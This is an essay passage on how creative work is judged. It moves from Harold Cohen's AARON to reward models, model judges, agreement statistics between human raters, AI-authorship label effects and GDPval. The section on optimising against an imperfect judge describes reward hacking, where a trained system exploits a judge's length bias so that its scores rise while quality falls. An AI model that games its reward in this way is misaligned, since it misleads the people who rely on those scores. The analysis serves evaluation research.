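The same formula can turn choices into scores. If Cohen had picked A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, their best-fitting scores would be about 1 apart. If B beat a third picture, C, equally often, the formula would predict that A beats C 88% of the time, even if he had never compared them. Scoring 100 pictures this way would take much less work than comparing all 4,950 pairs.

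The saving depends on the assumption that one scale can describe a person's taste. No single scale can describe the preferences of someone who prefers A to B for its colour, B to C for its drawing and C to A for its composition.

To score outputs that nobody has compared, developers train a reward model, which takes in an output and produces a single number. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained several to judge short stories. They took an existing language model and added a final layer that converts its internal activity into a score. For each pair of stories, they calculated the loss, a measure of how wrong the model was:

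loss = −log P(the preferred story beats the other)

If the model scores the preferred story 1 point higher than the other, it gives the right result a 73% chance, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that story 1 point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over thousands of pairs. Nobody has to say why a story won, because the model can use any feature of the text that helps it predict the choice.

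Developers can also use a model judge, a language model asked to score or compare outputs. They often give it a rubric, a written list of points to score against. A model judge requires no special training, but somebody has to write the instructions.

### How far this meets Cohen's objections

Cohen would no longer need to define the features himself. As his son Paul points out in Right Click Save, deep learning now finds them automatically. A reward model for AARON could have worked from the finished image instead of the numbers that produced it.

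The archive would also have been simple, since it needed only the pictures and Cohen's choices. Whenever he picked 12 pictures out of 100, he implicitly made 1,056 comparisons, because he preferred each of the 12 to each of the other 88. These comparisons would have been imperfect evidence of his taste, though, because a picture he kept for being the opposite of what he had intended would have counted as a success like any other.

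In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) built something close to the descriptive scheme Cohen thought he might need. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answered a language model's questions about their tastes. Another part of the system analysed the photographs whose ratings had been predicted badly and wrote descriptions of new properties that might explain the errors. A language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and the system used these scores to improve its predictions.

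The system's predictions for 45 photographs outside its training set were off by an average of 0.55 points. They were closer to each person's original ratings than other participants' predictions were, and closer than the person's own ratings when they judged the photographs again later. This is good evidence that a program can learn a lot about one person's taste from a few hundred ratings.

The result does not mean the system understood people's tastes better than they did. People's ratings vary a little from day to day. Comparing two sets of ratings by the same person includes the variation from both days, whereas comparing a steady prediction with the first set includes only the variation from the first day. The verbal descriptions helped very little overall. An image-recognition model trained on the same person's ratings had an average error of 0.56 without them.

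Reinforcement learning can get around the credit assignment problem by making a program more likely to repeat the choices that appear in high-scoring outputs, without working out which choice was responsible in any one case. AARON would have been well suited to this because it made so many choices at random. Suppose one choice, such as putting a figure in the foreground, improved a picture by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could see that effect in one picture, but if 800 pictures had the figure and 800 did not, the gap between their average scores would be about twice the size of a typical chance difference. AARON could make that many pictures in 16 nights, and a reward model could score them overnight.

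This works less well when the effect of one choice depends on many others, as Cohen believed it did in AARON. The results are also only as good as the scores, which depend on how closely a learned judge matches the person it is meant to replace.

### How well learned judges match people on writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited. They assumed the edited version was better and also used the writers' quality scores from before and after editing. They tested their models and several others on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections. Experts had judged four of the collections, and members of the public had judged the fifth.

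| Texts in the comparison | Best trained reward model | o3 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI writing | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Passages by two human writers | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
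| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The trained model's average is well above the 50% that guessing would score, but much of its lead comes from the first row, where a judge could do well by recognising which text AI had written. A commercial AI detector got 100% on those pairs. Without that row, the trained model averages 68% and OpenAI's o3 averages 63%. GPT-4o's average rises from well below chance to about 49%, because its worst results came from choosing AI writing over human writing almost every time.

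The comparison between two human writers is closest to Cohen's situation, since both passages are fairly good and spotting AI text doesn't help. On these pairs, the specially trained model did no better than o3, and each was right about two times out of three.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked nine professional writers to rank three versions of each of 100 AI drafts: the original, a randomly chosen edit, and the edit that the reward model scored highest among 20. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. When two versions differed by no more than half a point on the reward model's ten-point scale, an individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, agreement rose to 80%. A reward model like this could filter out the weakest work, but it would be little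 help in choosing between the best few.

Fein and colleagues had more data but no experts. They used readers' votes from an online short-fiction forum, with 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Their best reward models agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they trained a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing, agreement fell to 72%.

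Reasoning had the opposite effect in a different test. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used pairs of texts that did not differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length, which left mainly creativity, style and emotional effect to judge. Ordinary reward models were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those that wrote out their reasoning first were right 81.8% of the time. Individual models ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre, so a model with a good average could still be usually wrong about a particular kind of writing.

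Most reward models also learn from many people, who may disagree. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), seven reward models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on everyday questions of taste, and people's preferences split about 70 to 30. The Bradley-Terry model turns that split into a score difference of 0.85. The difference would be the same whether everyone mildly preferred one option or two groups firmly disagreed. A reward model trained only on Cohen's choices would have avoided this problem.

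### Graphic design

AARON made pictures, so evidence about visual work is more relevant to Cohen than evidence about stories. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers, split into two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. Both groups judged overall preference, and each also judged particular qualities such as typography, colour harmony or whether the layout matched the request.

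Zhu and colleagues then tested nine ready-made judges: six freely downloadable models that can interpret images and three specialised image scorers. None agreed with the majority of the designers more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. The estimated ceiling, based on how often a single designer matched the majority, was 74.1%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the trained model covered a little less than half the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

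The designers agreed much more consistently about typography and the placement of objects than about colour harmony. A reward model trained on a panel's votes might therefore have learned least about colour, which was Cohen's main interest for his last few decades. A model trained on Cohen's choices alone might have done better, provided they were consistent.

### Where model judges go wrong

Model judges usually do better when somebody has written down what the output must contain. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested judges on ranking texts by how fully the texts met detailed requirements. A small trained reward model scored 94.6 on a measure of correlation, close to the human annotators' 95.7, and a much larger ready-made model scored 93.6. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) included a small test of 30 pairs of texts. A model judge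 agreed with human reviewers 63.3% of the time about which text followed instructions better, but only 40.0% of the time about which was better creative writing.

Model judges may also favour the kind of writing models produce. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers rated stories by people and by AI about equally on most of 11 aspects of creativity. A model judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave them all perfect scores for originality and other aspects. Cohen could not have used a judge like that to choose a dozen pictures, because it would have rated all the candidates the same.

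Newer models still have this problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as judges, comparing sections of published academic papers with versions written by models. The judges chose the models' versions between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. The researchers assumed that the published sections were better, which may not always be true. They then used examples of expert writing to revise the judges' rubrics automatically. With the new rubrics, the judges ranked the human versions higher on papers outside the training set. This is encouraging, but the revised rubrics may partly reward signs of human authorship rather than quality, as an AI detector would.

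*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used two families of openly available models to test whether this favouritism might arise because training makes models favour predictable text, both as writers and as judges. Training did make the models' stories more predictable. But when asked which of two stories was more creative, the trained judges showed no stronger preference for the predictable one than the untrained versions did. Every trained judge also failed a simple competence check that the untrained versions passed. On scrambled text, some judges kept choosing the story in the same position.

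A second model does not necessarily catch the first one's mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of AI-written literature reviews, two model judges from different companies agreed more than 70% of the time on every quality they rated, including those on which they matched experts poorly, so they apparently made the same mistakes.

But model judges can sometimes replace experts better than other human raters can. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares experts' ratings of summaries with those of two model judges and paid online workers. The model judges were closer than the workers to the experts on coherence, factual consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the models and the workers did worse than chance. A developer who cannot afford experts may therefore do better with a model judge than with untrained people, at least for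 summaries.

Researchers can also investigate what a judge is responding to, which Cohen found hard to do with his own taste. *What is Good?* (2026) damaged one feature at a time in five well-known literary passages and recorded how a model's quality scores changed. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores slightly, while damaging the structure or voice lowered them much more. Because the passages were famous, the scores may have partly depended on whether the model recognised them. A similar test on pictures could have shown Cohen whether a reward model relied on colour, composition or something irrelevant.

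### Optimising against an imperfect judge

A small flaw in a judge can become serious when a developer trains another system to get high scores from it. The system may learn to exploit the flaw instead of improving its work. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Fein and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in their original data, where the more popular story was also the longer one 65% of the time. A judge could therefore have been right that often by always choosing the longer story. A reward model they trained without correcting for length strongly favoured longer stories, but it still agreed with readers about 70% of the time on a test that corrected for length.

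Suppose a developer uses such a judge for training, and readers like stories of about 500 words best, with quality falling as a story gets longer or shorter than that. The judge measures quality perfectly but adds six points for every 100 words.

| Length in words | Quality to readers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 39 |
| 400 | 24 | 48 |
| 500 | 25 | 55 |
| 600 | 24 | 60 |
| 700 | 21 | 63 |
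| 800 | 16 | 64 |

If the writing model starts with 300-word stories, training improves them at first. Once they grow past 500 words, they start getting worse, and by 800 words they are worse than they were at the start. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only the score would miss the decline.

Testing the judge before training might not have revealed the problem. If the developer had compared its rankings with readers' rankings on stories of 300 to 500 words, the judge would have ranked them all correctly, but training then produced longer stories. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once a system has been trained to get high scores from it.

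Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt, which should have made the two easy to tell apart. Yet online workers preferred the story ranked best only 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Some of the drop from 78% may be due to the change from forum readers to paid workers, but the result is a reason not to rely on the higher figure when using the reward model to judge AI stories.

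An imperfect judge can still help choose among a model's outputs. Chakrabarty and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of 20 edits, and professional writers liked the results. Selection is limited to what the model already produces, but repeated training against a judge can move the model towards outputs unlike any the judge has seen. *Aligning Autoresearch* warns that training against judges that rank AI "slop" above expert writing will encourage more slop.

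Developers can reduce the risk by regularly asking people to compare the system's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on their answers. Cohen's habit of looking at new pictures each morning served a similar purpose. A reward model trained on his choices from 1995 could not have reflected his growing boredom with AARON's shapes in 2009. If it had also controlled what AARON drew, AARON would probably have drawn more of what he used to like.

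### Satisfying a criterion and changing it

In a 1999 talk, Cohen distinguished between a rule and the criterion behind it. He argued that a program's creativity is ultimately limited by its ability to change its criteria, not its ability to change its code. A program that rewrote its own colour rules until its pictures scored well with a reward model would be changing its code to satisfy a fixed criterion. Cohen's move from abstract shapes to people, by contrast, changed what he wanted from a picture.

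Cohen put the test another way in Studio 360's *Robopainter* (2015), saying that a creative act must leave its creator with a different model of the world. AARON failed this test because it was the same program after making a picture as before. Edward Feigenbaum, who had invited Cohen to Stanford, disagreed in the same broadcast. He considered creativity a behaviour that makes observers wonder how anyone thought of it. By that standard AARON was creative, whether or not it had changed.

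Paul Cohen took up his father's test in his 2026 article. He accepted that machine learning had overcome many of the earlier obstacles, and that art-making programs could probably learn to do better with enough data and computing power. But as far as he knew, nobody had built one that was creative in his father's sense, because people still guide these programs by coding, prompting or voting for images.

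Two recent systems come close to being counterexamples. *Aligning Autoresearch* automatically rewrote the criteria in its judges' rubrics, and Abe and colleagues' system invented new properties to look for in photographs. In both cases, though, people set the goal that the new criteria served. The first system had to rank expert writing above AI writing, and the second had to predict a person's ratings.

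Other researchers have tried to teach or measure taste more directly:

- *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes testing whether a model can judge work by the standards of a particular period and group, such as poster designers around 2000. The model must apply different criteria to different work, but the person setting the task chooses them.
- *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that models can learn to judge and propose promising research ideas from the scientific community's response to earlier work. The community's response supplies the standard.
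- *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether a model can choose the better direction for a long task before the results are visible. This resembles the way Cohen used AARON's outliers to decide where to go next, except that the test has a fixed measure of which direction turned out better.

A sceptic could say that if any goal set from outside disqualifies a system, no system will ever pass. Whenever a program changes a criterion, it needs a further reason to prefer the new one, and critics can always ask where that reason came from. People have the same problem. Cohen's own standards came partly from his teachers and other painters. In the Orcas Center talk, he traced them further back, to personal and often idiosyncratic needs that he did not claim to have chosen.

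Cohen's 2001 wording avoids some of this difficulty because he asked only whether "enough" of the chain could be inside the program. That makes the test a matter of degree, though he did not say how much would be enough. Changing criteria at random would not count, since he expected criteria to develop slowly out of a long history, as they do in an artist's career. A stronger candidate would be a program that kept a record of its work, judged a standard it had been meeting to be inadequate, and replaced it for reasons that arose from that work rather than from a target someone had set.

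## How far human judges agree and what sways them

For more than forty years, Harold Cohen, who wrote AARON, was the only regular judge of its pictures. There is no known record of him rating pictures without knowing which version of AARON had made them, or returning to an old batch to see whether he would pick the same ones. There is also no known blind test in which other people compared AARON's drawings with human ones.

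Disagreement among judges may not have mattered to Cohen when he chose what to print, since AARON's pictures had to satisfy only him. Rating the same pictures on two different days might still have helped him by showing how much his choices depended on his mood.

Cohen claimed publicly in his 1994 text that AARON's works "hold their own more than adequately" among similar works by people. His own opinion is weak evidence, because he had spent two decades on the program, knew which works were AARON's, and had chosen the ones the public saw. An AI company is in the same position when its staff announce that their new model writes well. To support such a claim, the company needs judges who have no stake in the answer and a way to check whether their verdicts are reliable.

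### Experts without a definition

Psychologists who study creativity have long had to score work that has no answer key. According to *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012), most of them once focused on the individual's psychology. The psychologist Teresa Amabile argued that creativity could not be understood apart from its social setting, including other people and the constraints they impose.

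Amabile (1982) proposed the consensual assessment technique in *Social psychology of creativity*. Several people with experience in a field independently rate a set of works. They compare the works with one another rather than with an ideal, and receive no definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, each work's score is its average rating.

A researcher could try this on AARON by giving six painters 100 unlabelled drawings, half by AARON and half by people, and asking them to score each one from 1 to 7. The painters would have no rubric, so each would decide whether to reward composition, line or something else.

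The technique suits open-ended work because nobody has to write down the criteria first. Without written criteria, though, it depends on the judges agreeing, because the researcher has no other standard. The scores also apply only within the set being judged. The best drawing in a weak set may get a 7, but a researcher can't compare that score with a 5 from a stronger set.

Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT*, their critical review of the consensual assessment technique, that creativity researchers often call it a gold standard. But experts can agree and still be wrong by later standards. The juries of the Paris Salon, for example, repeatedly rejected painters whose work museums now compete to show.

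### Measuring agreement

Suppose two judges each go through 100 of AARON's pictures and decide which to keep.

| | Second judge keeps | Second judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge keeps | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| First judge rejects | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Two judges agree on 70 pictures out of 100, but they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. Each keeps 35% of the pictures, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both keep about 12.25% (0.35 × 0.35) and both reject about 42.25% (0.65 × 0.65).

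Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes its name from Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, and has nothing to do with Harold Cohen.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or about 0.34. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. These two judges reached about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

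Correcting for chance agreement matters most when judges reject nearly everything. If Harold Cohen had picked 12 pictures out of 100 and a stranger had picked 12 at random, they would have agreed on about 79 pictures on average, but only one or two of those would have been pictures they both chose.

A kappa of 0.34 is low, but several mediocre judges can make a fairly good panel. Each judge's verdict mixes something the others share with something peculiar to that judge, and averaging tends to cancel the peculiar part. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the result. If k judges have an average correlation of r with one another, then:

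reliability of their average = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With five judges and an average correlation of 0.34, this is 1.7/2.36, or about 0.72. If a second panel of five similar judges rated the same pictures, its averages should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.72. (Kappa and correlation are different measures, but they are equal in the example above because both judges keep the same number of pictures.)

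| Number of judges | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

Reliability only means that another panel would give similar scores. If half the judges care about colour and the other half about drawing, a large panel can produce a stable average that matches no individual judge's taste. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes that all the judges share.

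### Experts, general readers and AI writing

In 2023 experts still had little difficulty separating professional stories from AI ones. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) relied on expert judges, as Amabile had, but gave them specific questions. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed measures of creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three reading each story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another 12 from one-sentence summaries of the plots of those stories.

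The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. These models are now very old, so the study's findings about the judges are more useful today than the models' scores.

On single tests, the experts' average kappa was 0.41 (in a version of the statistic for more than two judges). When the researchers counted how many tests each story passed, the experts' totals had a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the noise, much as adding judges does. But the stories also differed widely in quality. Experts who could only spot the *New Yorker* story in each group would have produced much of that agreement, and the real experts might agree much less about 12 *New Yorker* stories.

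In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models the same instructions and sample passages, and also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The writers and 516 university-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of passages, judging writing quality and closeness to the author's style separately. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

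The study reports its results as odds ratios. Converted to percentages, the share of judgements that favoured the AI passage was roughly:

| AI passage | Judged on | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with samples | Quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted with samples | Style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Style | 74% | 80% |

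Experts and general readers gave opposite judgements on the quality of the AI passages produced by prompting. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing to the prompted passages in 82.7% of cases, which seems to conflict with the 73% implied by the table. But 82.7% is 124 of the 150 pairs, so it probably counts the pairs in which the human passage won most of the three votes, while the 73% counts individual votes. If each expert independently favours the human passage 73% of the time, a majority of three will favour it about 82% of the time.

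The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers tended to mention flow and clarity. Experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery or sentence structure served the meaning. Both groups had been asked which passage was better written, but they were partly judging different qualities.

The experts agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, so one general reader's choice barely predicts another's. The researchers compensated by using 19 general readers for each of these pairs and only three experts. If we treat kappa as a rough substitute for correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the 19 readers and 0.68 for the three experts. The general readers' collective verdict was therefore nearly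 as repeatable as the experts', so we can't dismiss it as noise.

Which group a developer should trust depends on who will use the work. The general readers are a better guide to what most people would enjoy, at least in a short passage, while a literary magazine would learn more from the experts. But the broad public is divided too. Of the more than 86,000 people who took a blind *New York Times* quiz, 54% preferred the AI passages.

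### What judges believe about the maker

Cohen thought viewers' beliefs about where a set of marks came from affected whether they saw a picture at all. He began AARON by asking what minimum condition makes a set of marks function as an image, and answered that the viewer must believe a person, or something like a person, made them on purpose. If he was right, a judge can't see the picture first and consider its maker afterwards, because seeing the marks as a picture already involves some belief about the maker.

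Visitors to the Tate Gallery in London watched AARON draw in 1983, and many left with a new drawing, according to Discover's *Artificial Genius*. They may have liked the drawing, or wanted a souvenir of the machine that drew it. At the Boston exhibition in 1995, the audience delighted in the robot washing its cups, and Cohen concluded that people were not much interested in the images. Computer Arts Society's *Case study* adds that people asked for pictures of the painting machines, and that talk of a "robot" artist annoyed Cohen because he had meant the machine only as a way of exhibiting the program.

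Nobody seems to have surveyed those visitors, so this is mostly Cohen's impression, but it is still a good reason not to treat an enthusiastic crowd as evidence about the pictures. A live demonstration of an AI model has the same problem, because the audience may be applauding the speed or the fact that a machine did it at all.

Experimenters can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the work by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about its maker. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes one such experiment, in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said that AI had made them.

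The effect of attributing work to AI can depend on what else people think they are looking at. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered their trust only when they believed the set included both human-written and AI-written profiles. Telling judges that they are comparing human and AI work may therefore be enough to make them suspicious.

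In short fiction, the penalty may be small or absent. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw no author. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

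However, the study was too small to rule out a penalty for the AI label. Given the reported averages and spread, the true gap between the human and AI labels could plausibly range from about 0.25 points in AI's favour to more than 0.6 points against it. People who felt positively about AI were much more willing to recommend the story with Claude's name on it, so opposite reactions among readers can average out to a gap near zero.

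The label greatly affected how much work people imagined. They typically guessed that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent six. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, whichever label they saw. This doesn't prove that imagined effort increased their enjoyment, because people may assume that a story they like took a long time to write.

People still guess who made a picture when it has no label, so removing labels does not remove beliefs about the maker. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog tried to identify the human works among 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. Participants also named a favourite, which they judged to be human 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human only 54.6%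 of the time. This link between favouring a picture and judging it human appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones.

Two explanations fit this result. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may decide that a person made it because they enjoy it. In the blog's test, participants chose a favourite after classifying the pictures, so the first explanation is possible. But Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, even though the AI poems got higher ratings overall. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither dataset can separate them.

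Researchers can hide who made each work, record judges' guesses about the maker, and report whether the main result also holds among judges who guessed wrong. This is safer than subtracting the effect of the guesses. If a judge guessed "human" because the work was good, the subtraction would remove some of the quality the researchers were trying to measure.

Guesses about authorship probably affected the writing studies too. In *Art or Artifice?*, the experts attributed more than 80% of the unlabelled GPT stories to AI. In the 2025 study, experts were much less likely to choose a prompted passage if AI-detection software could easily identify it, but this made little difference to general readers' choices. The experts may have disliked the clichés that gave the passage away, or the thought that AI had written it. Fine-tuning removed most of the clues, so experts had fewer clichés to dislike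 and less evidence of AI authorship.

A larger panel would not solve this problem, and a shared prejudice can even look like good agreement. Suppose two judges have unrelated tastes, but both know that a machine made 50 of the 100 pictures in front of them. If each keeps 10% of the machine's pictures and 60% of the others, each keeps 35 pictures, as in the earlier example, and on average they agree on 67 of the 100. Their kappa of 0.27 comes entirely from the prejudice, yet it is not far below the 0.34 of two judges with some taste in common.

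### Judging how a work was made

Some researchers think judges should know how a work was made. Simon Colton, a computer scientist who has written a painting program, argued that we should assess what the software does as well as its output. *Evaluating Creativity in Computational Co-Creative Systems* (Karimi, Grace and colleagues, 2018) summarises the three qualities he looked for in a program in 2008. Skill is the ability to make the product. Appreciation is the ability to assess what it has made by recognising patterns in it. Imagination is the ability to construct something new from existing works.

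AARON would do well on skill but badly on appreciation, because it could not assess a finished picture. It would probably also do badly on imagination, because it could not use its own earlier work. A panel that saw only the drawings could not have made these judgments.

An example supports Colton's case. A program that stored 1,000 of Harold Cohen's own drawings and printed one at random might do better than AARON in a blind test. Its output would be excellent, but nobody would call the program creative once they knew how it worked. Ventura's imaginary RASTER, which generates random pictures and keeps only the recognisable ones, raises the same difficulty for Ritchie's criteria, which apply only to output.

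Judging the process raises practical problems. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose to judge finished stories because an observer sees only part of how a work is made, and nobody can go back and watch the writing of a story from years ago. They also pointed out that researchers can't observe a language model's process in a form they can interpret. Similarly, Morbey (1993) noted in *AARON* that visitors could easily see the pictures Cohen's program made but not its code, just as they see a painting but not the thinking that produced it.

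Knowing the process can also lead judges to change their standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers after revealing that AI had written passages the writers preferred. Several lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it rather than for the quality of the text. Perhaps these writers had always cared about process and only now had reason to say so, or perhaps they adopted a new standard because they disliked what they had chosen under the old one. Researchers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they asked judges, before revealing anything, how much the process should count.

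The computer animator Larry Cuba called AARON a "Harold Cohen simulator". The Computer Arts Society reports from a 2001 interview that Cuba thought Cohen had only modelled his own drawing habits, and was sceptical that the program showed anything about drawing in general. Cohen readily acknowledged that AARON modelled his own habits. Another computer artist, Jean-Pierre Hébert, compared AARON to a mummy because it appeared alive but had nothing driving it.

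A good simulation of a good painter could make very good pictures, so Cuba's remark does not show that AARON's were bad. The remark also does not fit all of AARON's history. The 2006 colour scripts produced silvery greys that Cohen said he would never have used as a painter, so by then the program was doing more than repeating his habits.

The remark exposes a problem with using Cohen as the judge. If his taste shaped the rules and he then approved of the results, his approval shows mainly that the program matched his taste. Cohen's original question was what makes marks an image for people in general, so he needed other people's reactions to answer it. He got some from museum visitors, who clearly saw AARON's early marks as images. But this was a modest test, and passing it did not mean the visitors thought the drawings were good.

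In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, offers a different reason for caring about the maker. He argues that art is a social act between people, so we credit the person who wrote or used the software. On this view, a more sophisticated AARON would still not have been an artist unless people came to accept it as a social being. Neither a closer examination of its code nor a blind test of its pictures would settle whether it was an artist.

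Hertzmann's history of photography suggests that attitudes to how art is made can change a great deal. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire warned that photography would supplant or corrupt art, and many of his contemporaries thought a mechanical device could not produce art. By 1910 an American art museum had held an exhibition of photographs. Some viewers now give paintings lower ratings when they carry an AI label, but this tendency may fade in the same way, so repeating these experiments in twenty years with the same paintings and labels could produce quite different ratings.

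## How experts now judge the open-ended work of frontier models

Tests of frontier models on professional work now often hide which answer came from a machine, a precaution Cohen is not known to have taken with AARON. The role of experts varies. In one design, they compare finished pieces of work. In another, they list what a good answer must contain, and a model marks the answers against that list. In a third, they do the work themselves so that researchers can compare a model's decisions with theirs.

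### Blind comparison with professionals' work

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built a test from tasks that professionals had done in their own jobs. They recruited people from 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Each supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the finished work. A retail executive's task might be a revenue forecast or a presentation for senior managers. The team collected 1,320 tasks and published 220. The median published task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

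Other professionals from the same occupation judge the results. A grader reads the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking in writing. Graders often consider style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy. A first review took 109 minutes on average. Each model attempted every published task three times. Three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version, giving 1,980 verdicts per model.

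In the first results, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better, the highest share of the seven models. Because this measure counts ties in the model's favour, a model equal to the professional would score above 50%. If graders called a tenth of the comparisons ties, it would score 55%.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Random verdicts would agree about 50% of the time, so the graders' agreement was roughly two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The experts who compared literary passages in Chakrabarty's study reached about the same level of agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues also showed other experts some of GPT-5's work that had lost its comparison, and in 23% of the new ratings the experts preferred GPT-5's version.

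The most common rating for that losing work was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts all these losses equally, although some would matter much more to a client than others.

Removing the models' names did not fully hide which company had made them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders familiar with these systems could probably have recognised them, so blinding is least reliable for the graders who are best able to notice a model's habits.

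Some of the losses came from faults anyone could see, like those in AARON's garden, where people stood on each other's feet. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

The requests also included context that professionals often have to work out for themselves before starting. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

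### Scores since the first test

Models improved quickly on GDPval. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% against professionals in December 2025, about three months after the first results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* treats that score as parity with industry experts, but notes that the economic effects of AI remained muted.

Once models match the professionals, comparing the models with one another is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* does this by converting blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1,890. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. The rating alone does not show whether the work is good enough for a client to use.

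Published tasks also become less useful as tests, because developers can train on them or tune their models to them. Mercor, a company that supplies data for AI development, compared scores on the original public tasks with scores on a private, extended version.

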